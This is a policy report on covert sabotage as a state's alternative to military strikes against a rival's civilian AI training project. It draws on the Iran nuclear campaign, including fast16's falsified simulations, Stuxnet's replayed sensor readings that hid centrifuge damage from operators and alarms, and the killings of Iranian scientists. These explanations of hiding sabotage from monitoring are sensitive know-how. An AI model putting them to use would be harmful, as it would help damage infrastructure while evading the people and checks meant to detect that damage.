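# Covert Sabotage as an Alternative to Open Force Against Civilian Computing Projects

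## The problem that covert sabotage is meant to solve

Covert sabotage is damage that one state does to another's project while hiding or denying its part. States have used it against weapons programs, and since 2025 some strategists have proposed it as a way to slow a rival's work on artificial intelligence (AI). The proposal is meant to solve a problem with threats of open force. A state that fears a rival's civilian computing project can threaten to bomb it, but the rival has good reason to doubt the threat, because the rival has attacked no one and bombing the project would make the threatening state the aggressor.

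Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, describes such a case in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The United States leads China in the most advanced AI models by some months. In his scenario, a surprise breakthrough wipes out that lead, and American intelligence officers conclude that a data centre in China will soon produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes wants US agencies to work out beforehand how they could respond. His options range from diplomacy through espionage and cyberattack to military strikes on the data centres, possibly before the system exists. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, an article on a French technology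 site, quotes him as saying that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

The motive for sabotage is fear of a sudden shift in power. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to deny rivals the advantages of AGI, if it would upend the global balance of power. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, sees no sign so far that the US or Chinese government expects a sudden defeat. He writes that US officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts see a gradual contest. The problem would arise if either government came to expect such a defeat.

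The worried state wants to stop a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. At the frontier, a training run takes many thousands of advanced chips (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*). The project counts as civilian if a company or research body runs it for ordinary commercial or scientific ends. A government may subsidise it, buy its products or hope for military uses later, and armed forces may rent space in the same building, without turning the whole project into a weapons program.

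### A threat that is hard to believe

The first reason to doubt a threat of force is that nobody treats training an AI system as an offence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the AI policy analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that training is now normal and legitimate, while firing missiles at a data centre is unacceptable. They argue that governments would have to come to see large training runs as something close to an act of war before the threat could be credible.

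An attack on a nuclear power's territory also invites retaliation, and the attacker's leaders may decide that a rival with superior AI is a smaller danger than a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that even a cyberattack could carry this risk, since on their reading the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. The target can reason the same way, and if it concludes that the attacker would back down, it will keep its chips running.

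The threat also lacks a clear trigger. Everyone recognises a missile launch, but AI systems improve by steps, and a developer can enlarge its training runs a little at a time without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Mazarr adds that intelligence about another country's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. He concludes that the threat "just isn't credible", partly because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

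That last point has less force in the case Stokes describes, because a state that fears one training run in one place needs to hit only that place. But the strike might achieve little, since the owner can rebuild or move the work to another site. Nuclear threats avoid much of this problem because, as Karl Mueller of RAND explains in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, people take them seriously even if the chance of catastrophe is small. A threat to destroy data centers is terrifying only because it might lead to war, which both sides fear.

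### An act that looks like aggression

If the attacker went ahead anyway, its lawyers would want to call the strike preemptive, meaning that it forestalled an attack the other side was about to launch. Mueller distinguishes this from preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be worse off fighting later. He notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. Bombing a data centre because of what a model might do after its training ends is clearly preventive.

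The response to Stokes's report gives a small indication of the likely reaction to a strike. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called strikes based on how the data centres might one day be used "the height of recklessness". An article on the Chinese news site Guancha, 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), uses much the same phrase in its headline and presents the proposal as an attempt to turn a technology that does not yet exist into a pretext for attacking China's civilian infrastructure. Both were responding only to a think tank's planning advice. After an actual strike, Beijing could make the same argument and also point to casualties.

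Even a state already at war may give a military reason for attacking civilian data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel opened a war against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an attack in Bahrain damaged a third. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes the series as unprecedented. According to The Intercept (2026), Iranian state television justified the attacks by saying the centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work, but the outlet's reporters could not establish whether the sites had military uses. A data centre that an army owns or operates is a lawful target, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, while one that a cloud company runs for civilian customers has legal protection. Many fall between the two because armed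 forces buy commercial computing, and UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* warns that military and civilian work now share the same buildings. A state that attacked in peacetime could not offer Iran's justification, because it would have no enemy operations to disrupt.

A military strike on a civilian computing project would look like aggression. The attacker would therefore face severe consequences, so the target doubts that the strike will come. In this report, "the gap between threat and provocation" means the mismatch between a threat of military force and the peaceful, usually lawful activity it is meant to stop.

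Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) dispute that the attacker would be in the wrong. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is the coercive party, and that a rival that sabotages the project is defending itself. They expect more people to accept this view over time, and point out that the idea of keeping the peace through the threat of mutual nuclear destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

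The historical point is fair, but the claim of self-defence depends on knowing that the computation under attack is a bid for dominance. A firm training a better commercial model and a state racing for supremacy would use similar chips in similar buildings, so other governments would have to take the attacker's word for which one it had bombed. Norms may well shift as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but a state that feels endangered cannot count on their shifting in time.

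### What deniable sabotage offers

The United States could instead sabotage the Chinese data centre covertly, without a missile strike. Equipment would fail, the training run would stop for some weeks, and Washington would say nothing. It would not need to make a credible threat beforehand or defend a strike to allies, courts or voters afterwards. Even if China's leaders suspected or knew the truth, they could call the failure an accident and avoid having to choose publicly between retaliation and humiliation. They might still retaliate later or in kind, or they might not retaliate at all.

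Mueller thinks it is safe to assume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, given US sensors and how few countries could try. Quieter methods may let an attacker stay hidden, and an attacker that expects to stay hidden is very hard to deter with threats of retaliation. Some of these methods would probably also provoke less outrage. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, places open strikes on civilian AI projects far outside the current rules of international conduct, but regards cyberattacks as already normal.

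Sabotage gives the worried state an alternative to threatening air strikes, but it doesn't make that threat more believable. How much sabotage can achieve is uncertain because, as Mueller cautions, attacks small or subtle enough to conceal may also have smaller effects. He advises against secretly attacking a serious adversary unless the attacker is confident that the attack is worthwhile and is ready for the consequences if it is exposed.

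### Terms

Ordinary speech treats several of the words in this subject as interchangeable. They have fixed meanings here.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covert operation | An operation whose sponsor hides or officially denies its role, even if everyone can see the effects | Smoke from a burning data centre is on the evening news, and no government admits to the fire |
| Clandestine operation | An operation that its sponsor wants nobody to notice at all | An intruder spoils a computation, and the engineers blame their own mistake |
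| Deniability | A sponsor's ability to disown an act because no one can, or no one chooses to, prove responsibility in public | A minister denies everything, and the victim keeps its evidence locked away |
| Open secret | An act whose sponsor is widely known but has not officially acknowledged it | Every newspaper names the agency behind the fire, and the agency declines to comment |
| Attribution | Establishing who carried out an attack, privately or in public | Investigators identify the intruder and tell their president but not the press |
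| Escalation | A rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict | The victim of a cyberattack replies with an air strike |
| Credibility | The degree to which a target believes that the other side will carry out a threat or promise | A developer ignores an ultimatum because it expects no attack |

An operation can change from clandestine to covert when engineers discover the intruder's code, and then become an open secret if someone leaks the story to a newspaper. The attacker may still be able to deny responsibility, as long as the victim prefers not to press the accusation.

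### Four tests

Whether sabotage solves a state's problem depends first on how long it delays the target. The value of the delay depends on what the attacker can do with the time, such as catching up, negotiating or preparing defences. Delaney, assessing whether China would interfere with American AI development, counts only attacks that set it back by at least six months. That is a useful scale when the gap between the two countries' best models is itself a matter of months. A delay of a few weeks would change little, particularly if the victim then guarded its next attempt better.

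The second test is whether sabotage avoids escalation. The fair comparison is with the state's other choices, including an open strike and doing nothing. Calm in the week after a secret attack is weak evidence that it avoided escalation, because the attack could still lead to war two years later.

A third consideration is what the target learns from the attack. A missile strike makes the attacker's opposition clear, but a target that mistakes sabotage for an accident learns nothing about that opposition. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can discourage a developer whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. That seems right if the developer knows someone is interfering, but a developer that blames its own engineers will fix the fault and start again. Political scientists have studied whether secret acts can work as costly signals, which are actions that show a state's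 resolve because a state without it would not take them.

The last test is what conduct the attack makes more acceptable. If a state damages civilian computers abroad and gets away with it, other states can use that precedent to justify attacking its civilian computers. The United States would have many such targets because its AI industry is large and mostly private.

A method can do well on one test at the expense of another. More damage usually means more delay, but also more evidence for investigators to find. An attacker that leaves hints of its identity sends a clearer message but loses some of its protection against a response.

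### Why Iran, and where it may mislead

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from the campaign against Iran's nuclear program. For about two decades before the conflict turned into open war, that campaign used malware (most famously Stuxnet), killings and explosions. No proposed attack on an AI project has a comparable record of results. Participants in the debate also make this comparison. Mueller remarks that nearly all the methods a state might use against AI development are familiar from preventive action, taken or only considered, against states developing nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja favour Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage rivals' bids for AI dominance, and they liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear efforts.

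Iran differs from the data centre case because foreign governments already suspected its uranium enrichment program of a military purpose when the sabotage began. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at higher concentrations, a bomb. The saboteurs therefore already had much of their justification, and governments that disliked the method could still sympathise with the aim. A company training a commercial model attracts far less suspicion of this kind, if any. Even if other states tolerated the sabotage of centrifuges, they might not tolerate the wrecking of a cloud provider's computers, on which their own banks and hospitals might also depend.

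## 2005 to 2012: malware against Iran's calculations and centrifuges

The earliest malware that analysts have linked to the campaign against Iran, called fast16, made engineering software give wrong answers rather than breaking machines. Its likely victims were Iranian scientists working on a nuclear bomb. Its programmers finished the surviving version in the summer of 2005, but the public learned what it did only in April 2026, from *fast16* (2026) by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne.

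### Fast16 and the false simulations

Engineers use simulation software to predict how a car will crumple in a crash or how an explosion will deform metal. The Fast16 malware altered such programs as the computer loaded them. The programs then ran as usual but gave some false results.

Fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same network, so an engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on another of those computers would probably get the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS notes that a check on a separate system would have defeated the operation. The malware kept to the local network and did not install itself on computers that had any of 18 security products. Those limits made discovery less likely, but they also left some computers that would still give the right answer.

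Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found a sample of fast16 in 2019 but couldn't decipher it for years. According to NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, his collaborator Vitaly Kamluk worked out how it operated in 2026, with AI models checking his analysis. They still didn't know which calculations it falsified. The code matched parts of programs for crash tests, building structures and water flow, and Kamluk feared that someone had meant to corrupt civil engineers' work, which could kill people who used what they built. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an outside analysis published soon after, offered a guess that fast16 made materials look stronger than they were.

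A month later, the security company Symantec identified which simulations the malware altered. Symantec's *Fast16* names two target programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which can model both explosions and car crashes. Car-crash simulations on an infected copy would still have given correct results, because the malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material had passed a density that uranium reaches under the shock of an implosion. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a uranium core until a runaway nuclear chain reaction is possible.

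It is less clear what a bomb designer would have concluded. In Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the journalist Kim Zetter reports that two Symantec researchers believe the false figures showed too little pressure in the core, making a sound design look like a failure. Symantec is more cautious in its own text, leaving open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or results that made no sense, and warning that an expert might have noticed the inconsistencies. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told Zetter that a reduction of 1 to 5 percent would probably not have looked unusual. But some of the rules Symantec describes could cut a value to a tenth of its true size or less if the simulation ran far enough, which would be much harder to miss.

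The engineers may have noticed that something was wrong. Symantec found that the attackers had tailored fast16 to as many as ten versions of the simulation software, and that they added one older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers blamed the software and went back to an earlier release, and the attackers learned of this and adapted fast16 to it. If so, the attackers had a continuing source of information about the project. The engineers' misdiagnosis would also have been about the best result a covert operation can achieve once its effects are visible. However, the only evidence for this account is the order in which the attackers added the versions.

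### Who built fast16, and whether it worked

The clue to fast16's sponsor comes from tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. The tools included a list of other malware that American operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with advice on whether to treat it as friendly or withdraw. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Someone at the NSA evidently knew of the malware and did not regard it as hostile, which points to the United States or an ally but does not show which. When NPR asked, the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) said they had nothing to offer, and the Israeli military did not reply.

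Albright thinks Iran was the target because of the date, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, though he told Zetter that he could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. He also says that academic publications show both programs were in use in Iran at the time. SentinelLABS points to reports about LS-DYNA and Iran's suspected breaches of the 2015 nuclear agreement, but such evidence concerns a later period. For example, a review of Iranian computer modelling by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) deals mainly with work after 2016.

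The date also poses a difficulty. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted the weapons part of its nuclear program in 2003, two years before the programmers finished this version of fast16. If that was right, fast16 may have had few Iranian bomb simulations to falsify. But Israeli and German agencies believed that Iran resumed the work in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, mainly as computer simulation, which would have made the simulations unusually valuable to Iran and to anyone who wanted to sabotage them.

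Nobody has documented any damage, and no victim has described being affected. Guerrero-Saade is sure that someone deployed the malware, because otherwise he could not have found it. But the sample turned up on VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files, in October 2017, and Zetter thinks the Shadow Brokers may have put it there. If so, it could have come from the NSA files they stole and never have been on a victim's computer. The NSA's advice to its operators is better evidence of use, because it would make little sense to warn them about a program that wasn't running anywhere. Albright expects wasted time and resources and low morale, but he is reconstructing what the attackers hoped for.

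Fast16 is the closest precedent for covertly spoiling a training run, because the attackers targeted a computation and left the equipment intact. It remained secret for about twenty years. It is not known to have caused any delay, and if the engineers never found it, it sent them no signal.

### The first attack on the centrifuges

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, dates from the same period as fast16. According to Zetter, its makers registered internet addresses for it in November 2005 and tested it in the United States early in 2006. President George W. Bush authorised the operation after seeing the results, and a Dutch agent secretly installed the malware in Iran in the autumn of 2007. American officials described the operation to David Sanger of the *New York Times*, who published the story in June 2012. The United States and Israel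 have never officially acknowledged the operation.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes Stuxnet as a digital version of the older practice of supplying Iran with doctored mechanical and electrical equipment. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, analyzed the malware in his laboratory, and his paper is still the fullest account of what it did.

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Iran's standard model, the IR-1, came from a European design of around 1970 that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran never got it to run reliably, so it built new centrifuges faster than the old ones broke. Its engineers grouped the centrifuges into cascades of 164 and added a protection system that isolated a failing machine while the others kept running. If isolating several machines made the gas pressure rise, a relief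 valve let the excess out.

Langner shows how the first version of Stuxnet used this protection system to attack the plant. The malware took over the controllers that operated the valves and recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. During an attack it played the recording in a loop, so operators and automatic alarms received only normal readings. Meanwhile it closed the outlets of the cascade and kept the relief valves shut while gas continued to flow in. The rising pressure put extra strain on the rotors, the spinning cylinders inside the centrifuges. The attack ended before the damage became dramatic.

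Langner concludes that the attackers wanted to shorten the life of the rotors, which might break long after an attack had finished. The attackers could have let the pressure keep rising until the gas turned solid and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would have examined the wreckage and found the cause fairly easily. At a plant where centrifuges broke all the time, a few more failures would cause little alarm. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) supports this reading. By late 2007 the attack was apparently active against six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, enough to damage many machines without making the operator suspicious.

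Outsiders don't know how many centrifuges, if any, this version broke. It depended on such exact knowledge of the plant that a change in the layout could stop it from working, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in a cascade.

### The second attack and its discovery

In 2009 the attackers switched to targeting the centrifuges' motors. The new version of the malware raised the centrifuges' speed by about a third for fifteen minutes. Roughly a month later it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up, which took fifty minutes in all. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds and may crack each time. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (December 2010), Albright, Brannan and Walrond calculated that the top speed in the code was close to the speed at which the rotor's aluminium would fail. They doubted that the motors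 could reach it in fifteen minutes, but thought that a somewhat lower speed might still destroy the machines.

This version's speed attack was less well hidden than the pressure attack. Langner found that only the pressure attack played back recorded readings, though popular accounts often say the speed attack did too. The speed attack suspended the plant's own control program, so any display that relied on that program would have kept showing the last normal value. An experienced engineer looking for a fault would eventually have found the suspended program. Langner adds that staff in the hall might have heard 164 centrifuges winding down and starting up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

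The new version also copied itself across local networks and USB sticks, whereas someone had to bring the first version to the right computer on a USB stick or an engineer's laptop. To spread, it exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Windows and used stolen digital certificates to pass as legitimate software. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, discovered it in June 2010. It infected roughly 100,000 computers around the world.

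Langner believes that contractors who worked at Natanz carried Stuxnet on their laptops to other clients, whose networks connected to still others. He thinks the popular story that a programming error let it escape from Natanz onto the internet is impossible, because an infected controller contained no code for spreading to other computers. The malware sent its makers details of the computers it infected, so they evidently expected it to reach bystanders and tracked its spread.

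The discovery of the second version also exposed the first. The attackers had left the pressure attack in the new code but disabled it, and Langner doubts that anyone would have recognised what the earlier version was without that leftover code.

Langner gives a practical and a political explanation for why the attackers became careless. The practical one is that they may have lost the people who had been getting them into the plant, and a program that spreads by itself can do without such help. The political one is that the specialists in nuclear sabotage lost control of the operation to a larger organisation, with "a new center of gravity in Maryland", where the NSA has its headquarters. Langner suspects that these newcomers cared less about Iran than about finding out what digital weapons could do. Discovery would even have benefited them by showing other countries what the United States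 could do, though he stops short of saying that they wanted to be discovered.

The practical explanation is better supported. Lost access would be enough to explain the aggressive spreading that got Stuxnet caught. The missing playback does not prove indifference to detection, because Langner himself says that playback would not have worked on the smaller controllers that ran the motors and was hardly needed there. Leaving the old attack in the code does look careless, but Langner infers the newcomers' motives from that sort of carelessness and from how eagerly officials later talked to Sanger. Officials may boast about an operation whatever it achieved.

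The attackers could not have called Stuxnet off. They could not disable the malicious code once it had infected a controller, and in August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider cut the connection to the servers they had used to monitor and update the campaign. Zetter writes that Stuxnet was meant to gain time and bring Iran back to negotiations. If Iran had offered a deal in return for an end to the sabotage, the attackers could have stopped sending new versions, but those already running at Natanz would have continued.

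### How much time Stuxnet bought

The best evidence comes from neither the attackers nor Iran. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that monitors nuclear programs, regularly reported how many centrifuges Iran had installed at Natanz and how many were enriching uranium. The trouble was most visible in a section called module A26, which had 18 cascades. Albright and colleagues set out the figures from the IAEA's reports:

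| Date | Cascades enriching uranium | Cascades under vacuum, without uranium | Cascades disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | At most 1 | 11 |

Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed across the plant in November 2009, the highest number up to then. Over the following months it disconnected 11 A26 cascades containing 1,804 centrifuges and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in all, roughly 12 percent of those installed. The replaced centrifuges were a larger share of those in use, since by Langner's count only about 4,000 were operating in the summer of 2010.

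Some of these machines would have broken anyway, since officials close to the IAEA put the ordinary failure rate of the IR-1 at up to ten percent a year. The failures in the winter of 2009 to 2010 were unusual because so many machines seem to have broken within a few months, mostly in one place. Albright and colleagues considered whether Iran had fitted A26 with a bad batch, but objected that this would not explain why the machines had run so long before failing. They judged Stuxnet a reasonable explanation. The timing also fits, because Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in November 2010 that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites a year and several months earlier.

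Still, they could not confirm that Natanz used the type of motor equipment the code targeted. Three years later, Langner still had no information on how many controllers Stuxnet had infected, and he acknowledged that the 2009 problems at Natanz could in theory have had another cause. Inspectors' reports are the evidence for the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges, but Stuxnet's role in breaking them is only inferred, though with good reason.

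Although the number of centrifuges fell, Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed at the higher rate for many months. Albright and colleagues suggest that the operators may have quickly replaced broken machines in the cascades that were still enriching. During 2010 Iran fed in more uranium for each kilogram of product, which suggests that the centrifuges were working inefficiently, possibly because of the damage. In August six cascades in A26 were still out of use, and in November the plant briefly stopped enriching altogether. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) raised the possibility that Stuxnet caused the halt, but Iran never gave a reason.

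By early 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security had concluded in a draft report that Stuxnet set back Iran's centrifuge program in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium (quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack*, 2011). The uranium stock was the more urgent concern for a government worried about how soon Iran could make a bomb. Slower expansion still mattered, because a larger plant would have added to the stock faster.

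Langner estimates a much longer setback of two years but gives no calculation for it. He also reports that Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in storage in the summer of 2010, more than it was operating, and argues from this that destroying every working machine at once would have gained the attackers no more time than quiet sabotage did. But if Iran could replace all its working centrifuges from stock, it is hard to see how losing a thousand of them delayed it by two years. Most of the delay would have to come from the engineers' lost confidence and their search for a fault they could not find. That delay may have been considerable, but nobody has measured it.

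Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued in 2013 that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), she said the malware revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden and encouraged Iran to improve its security. After the malware was discovered, Iran had more centrifuges than before and enriched uranium to higher levels. Intelligence agencies replied that Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production.

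The growth that Barzashka describes appears in the IAEA's data, but the data do not show that Stuxnet caused it. Iran had been adding centrifuges steadily before the breakdown in A26, so it would probably have continued anyway. Her point about security is more persuasive, although a victim can learn from an attack where its defences are weak only if it discovers the attack. The intelligence agencies published no figures to support their assurance, and some of them may have been judging their own work. It is quite possible that Iran lost production in 2009 and 2010 but ended up with a plant that was harder to sabotage.

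Even a short delay was expensive for the attackers. Langner argues that they must have tested the malware on a working copy of an Iranian cascade with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges would have reacted quite differently. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), the political scientist Rebecca Slayton estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But she thought the benefits they expected were probably about a hundred times larger than the costs, so the price is unlikely to have influenced their decision.

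In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay argued from the same difficulties that digital weapons favour strong states and make attack harder than defence, contrary to what many people had assumed. In his view, only a strong state could have managed an operation as complex as Stuxnet, and even that state gained only a marginal advantage. Fast16 fits his account, since its developers needed a detailed understanding of nuclear weapons physics and, apparently, regular updates on which software the engineers were using.

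### Iran's response

Iran did not retaliate for Stuxnet before the summer of 2010, but there is no sign that it knew of the attack before then, so those three years of calm can't be used to judge its restraint. Even after the discovery, Iran's experts may have been slow to investigate. A former member of the country's computer emergency team told Langner that in 2010 the team did no tests of its own and followed his published findings.

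When Iranian leaders spoke about the attack, they played it down. The Congressional Research Service's *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* (2010) records their claim that it had done only minor damage. On 23 November 2010 Salehi said vigilant staff had found the virus and prevented it from harming equipment. Within a week President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad contradicted him, admitting that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Albright and colleagues thought the IAEA's figures implied far more serious damage than either man conceded. Both men had an interest in hiding the plant's weakness, though a government may also keep quiet to avoid pressure to retaliate.

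Meanwhile Iran repaired the plant, replacing the broken centrifuges with hundreds of new ones despite international sanctions on nuclear equipment. Ahmadinejad said that experts had taken steps to prevent another such attack. Zetter believes that the discovery also kept hurting the program, because engineers now had reason to suspect sabotage behind every fault. That is plausible, and an attacker would get this benefit only after the sabotage was discovered, but she offers no evidence of how much work the suspicion disrupted.

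In their first assessment, Albright and colleagues had warned that countries hostile to the United States might feel justified in attacking American facilities in return. Somewhat similar attacks followed. From late 2011 to mid-2013, attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, at times preventing customers from reaching their accounts. In August 2012, malware wiped the data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, although oil production continued. American officials blamed Iran for both. In 2016, US prosecutors charged seven Iranians with the bank attacks, alleging that their employers worked for Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

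The best public evidence of a motive is an internal NSA memo from April 2013, which The Intercept published two years later. The memo states that, according to intercepted communications, the attacks on the banks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. It makes no such direct claim about the attack on Aramco, but it notes that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack four months earlier, in April 2012, and that Iran had learned from it.

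"Western activities" could mean Stuxnet, but it could also include the sanctions that the United States and Europe were then tightening on Iran's banks and oil exports. The groups that claimed responsibility gave different reasons, one saying it was protesting an anti-Muslim film and the other citing Saudi policy in the Middle East. It is reasonable to read the bank attacks as retaliation for the whole campaign against the nuclear program, while the Aramco attack looks more like a reply to the attack on Iran's oil industry. No one has shown that the companies damaged in either case had anything to do with sabotaging Natanz.

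## 2010 to 2021: killings of scientists, explosions at Natanz and Iran's responses

While Stuxnet was still running undetected at Natanz, someone began killing Iranian nuclear scientists. On 12 January 2010 a bomb killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a 51-year-old physicist, as he opened his car door outside his house in north Tehran. Roblin writes in *Did Israel Kill Scientists in an Attempt to 'Eliminate' Iran's Nuclear Program?* that someone watching him set it off by remote control. Over the next two years attackers killed three more men and wounded a fourth, Fereydoon Abbasi. The next killing, in November 2020, was of the man who had run Iran's nuclear weapons program.

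### The victims and the suspects

| Date | Man | His work | The attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2010 | Masoud Ali-Mohammadi | Physics professor, a leader of the former weapons program | A bomb on a parked motorbike killed him |
| 29 November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineer, a leader of the former weapons program | A motorcyclist stuck a magnetic bomb to his car in traffic |
| 29 November 2010 | Fereydoon Abbasi | Physicist who had worked on the device that starts a bomb's chain reaction | A separate bomb wounded him |
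| 23 July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Postgraduate in electrical engineering | Two gunmen shot him |
| 11 January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Senior figure at the Natanz enrichment plant | A magnetic bomb on his car killed him |
| 27 November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Head of the former weapons program and of its successor | A remote-controlled machine gun shot him on a road east of Tehran |

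The attackers knew a lot about these men. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025) says Ali-Mohammadi, Shahriari, Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh had worked together since the 1990s and became leaders of the Amad Plan, Iran's secret weapons program of the early 2000s. In records of their 2003 meetings, which Israeli agents stole from Tehran in 2018, Ali-Mohammadi warned that the group must conceal its neutron research because they had no other explanation for it. Rezaeinejad's role is less clear, though the head of Iran's nuclear program later confirmed that he had one.

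At various times, Iran blamed Israel, the United States and Britain for the killings. William Tobey, who had served on the US National Security Council under three presidents, wrote in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2012) that nobody could be sure who was responsible and that all three governments had denied involvement. According to a later news report reproduced on the blog Law in Action, however, Israel neither confirmed nor denied a part in the five deaths between 2010 and 2020.

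Iran's public evidence against Israel was a televised confession by Majid Jamali Fashi, a 24-year-old kick-boxer whom its counter-intelligence service had arrested. He said that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, had trained him and paid him $120,000 to kill Ali-Mohammadi. Iran hanged him in May 2012, according to The National Interest's *How Israel Tried to Destroy Iran's Nuclear Program*. A confession by a man facing execution is poor evidence, but The Economist's *The father of Iran's nuclear programme is assassinated* (2020) reports that Western officials widely acknowledge that Israel carried out the killings of 2010 to 2012.

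Israel's leaders came closest to publicly claiming responsibility in the case of Fakhrizadeh. In 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had shown his picture at a press conference and said to "remember that name". Within hours of the shooting, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, wrote of "serious indications" of an Israeli role. Krzyzaniak (2020), in *Four ways the killing of Iran's nuclear scientist will undercut US national security*, thought that senior American officials might have known beforehand. The evidence he gave is only suggestive: the US secretary of state had met Netanyahu a week earlier, and President Donald Trump had recently asked for options to strike the nuclear program.

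### What Iran lost with the dead

Tobey doubts that killing scientists can do more than delay a weapons program, and he thinks even a delay is hard to achieve. Such programs employ hundreds of key people, and a country with enough scientists to start one can usually replace several of them. An attacker must also predict whose skills the program will need next. Past achievements and seniority are poor guides, because a mature program may depend more on engineers and technicians than on famous physicists.

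His main example comes from the Second World War. In December 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg to a lecture in Zurich by Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most celebrated physicist. Berg had a pistol and orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he heard signs that Germany was close to an atomic bomb. He heard none and did not shoot. Several American bomb scientists had studied with Heisenberg but tended to overestimate his role in the German program, which by then was doing very little. Berg could therefore have killed him without delaying a German bomb.

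Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, replied within weeks in *Assassination as Non-Proliferation* (Wellerstein, 2012), arguing that a program's size matters less than its structure. Some people hold much of what a project has learned in their heads and connect groups that would otherwise not understand each other's work. He thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by August 1945 if J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had all died in 1943 or 1944. Their deaths might have mattered little in 1941, when others could still have grown into their jobs, or in July 1945, when the work was nearly done.

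This reply relies on the idea of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends on it so heavily that the world could in principle lose the ability. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* (2026) applies their thesis to Iran. An engineer can learn from a drawing how to connect a cascade of centrifuges, but can learn why it keeps failing only from experience. Such knowledge is lost for good only if the work stops for a whole generation and nobody passes anything on to students.

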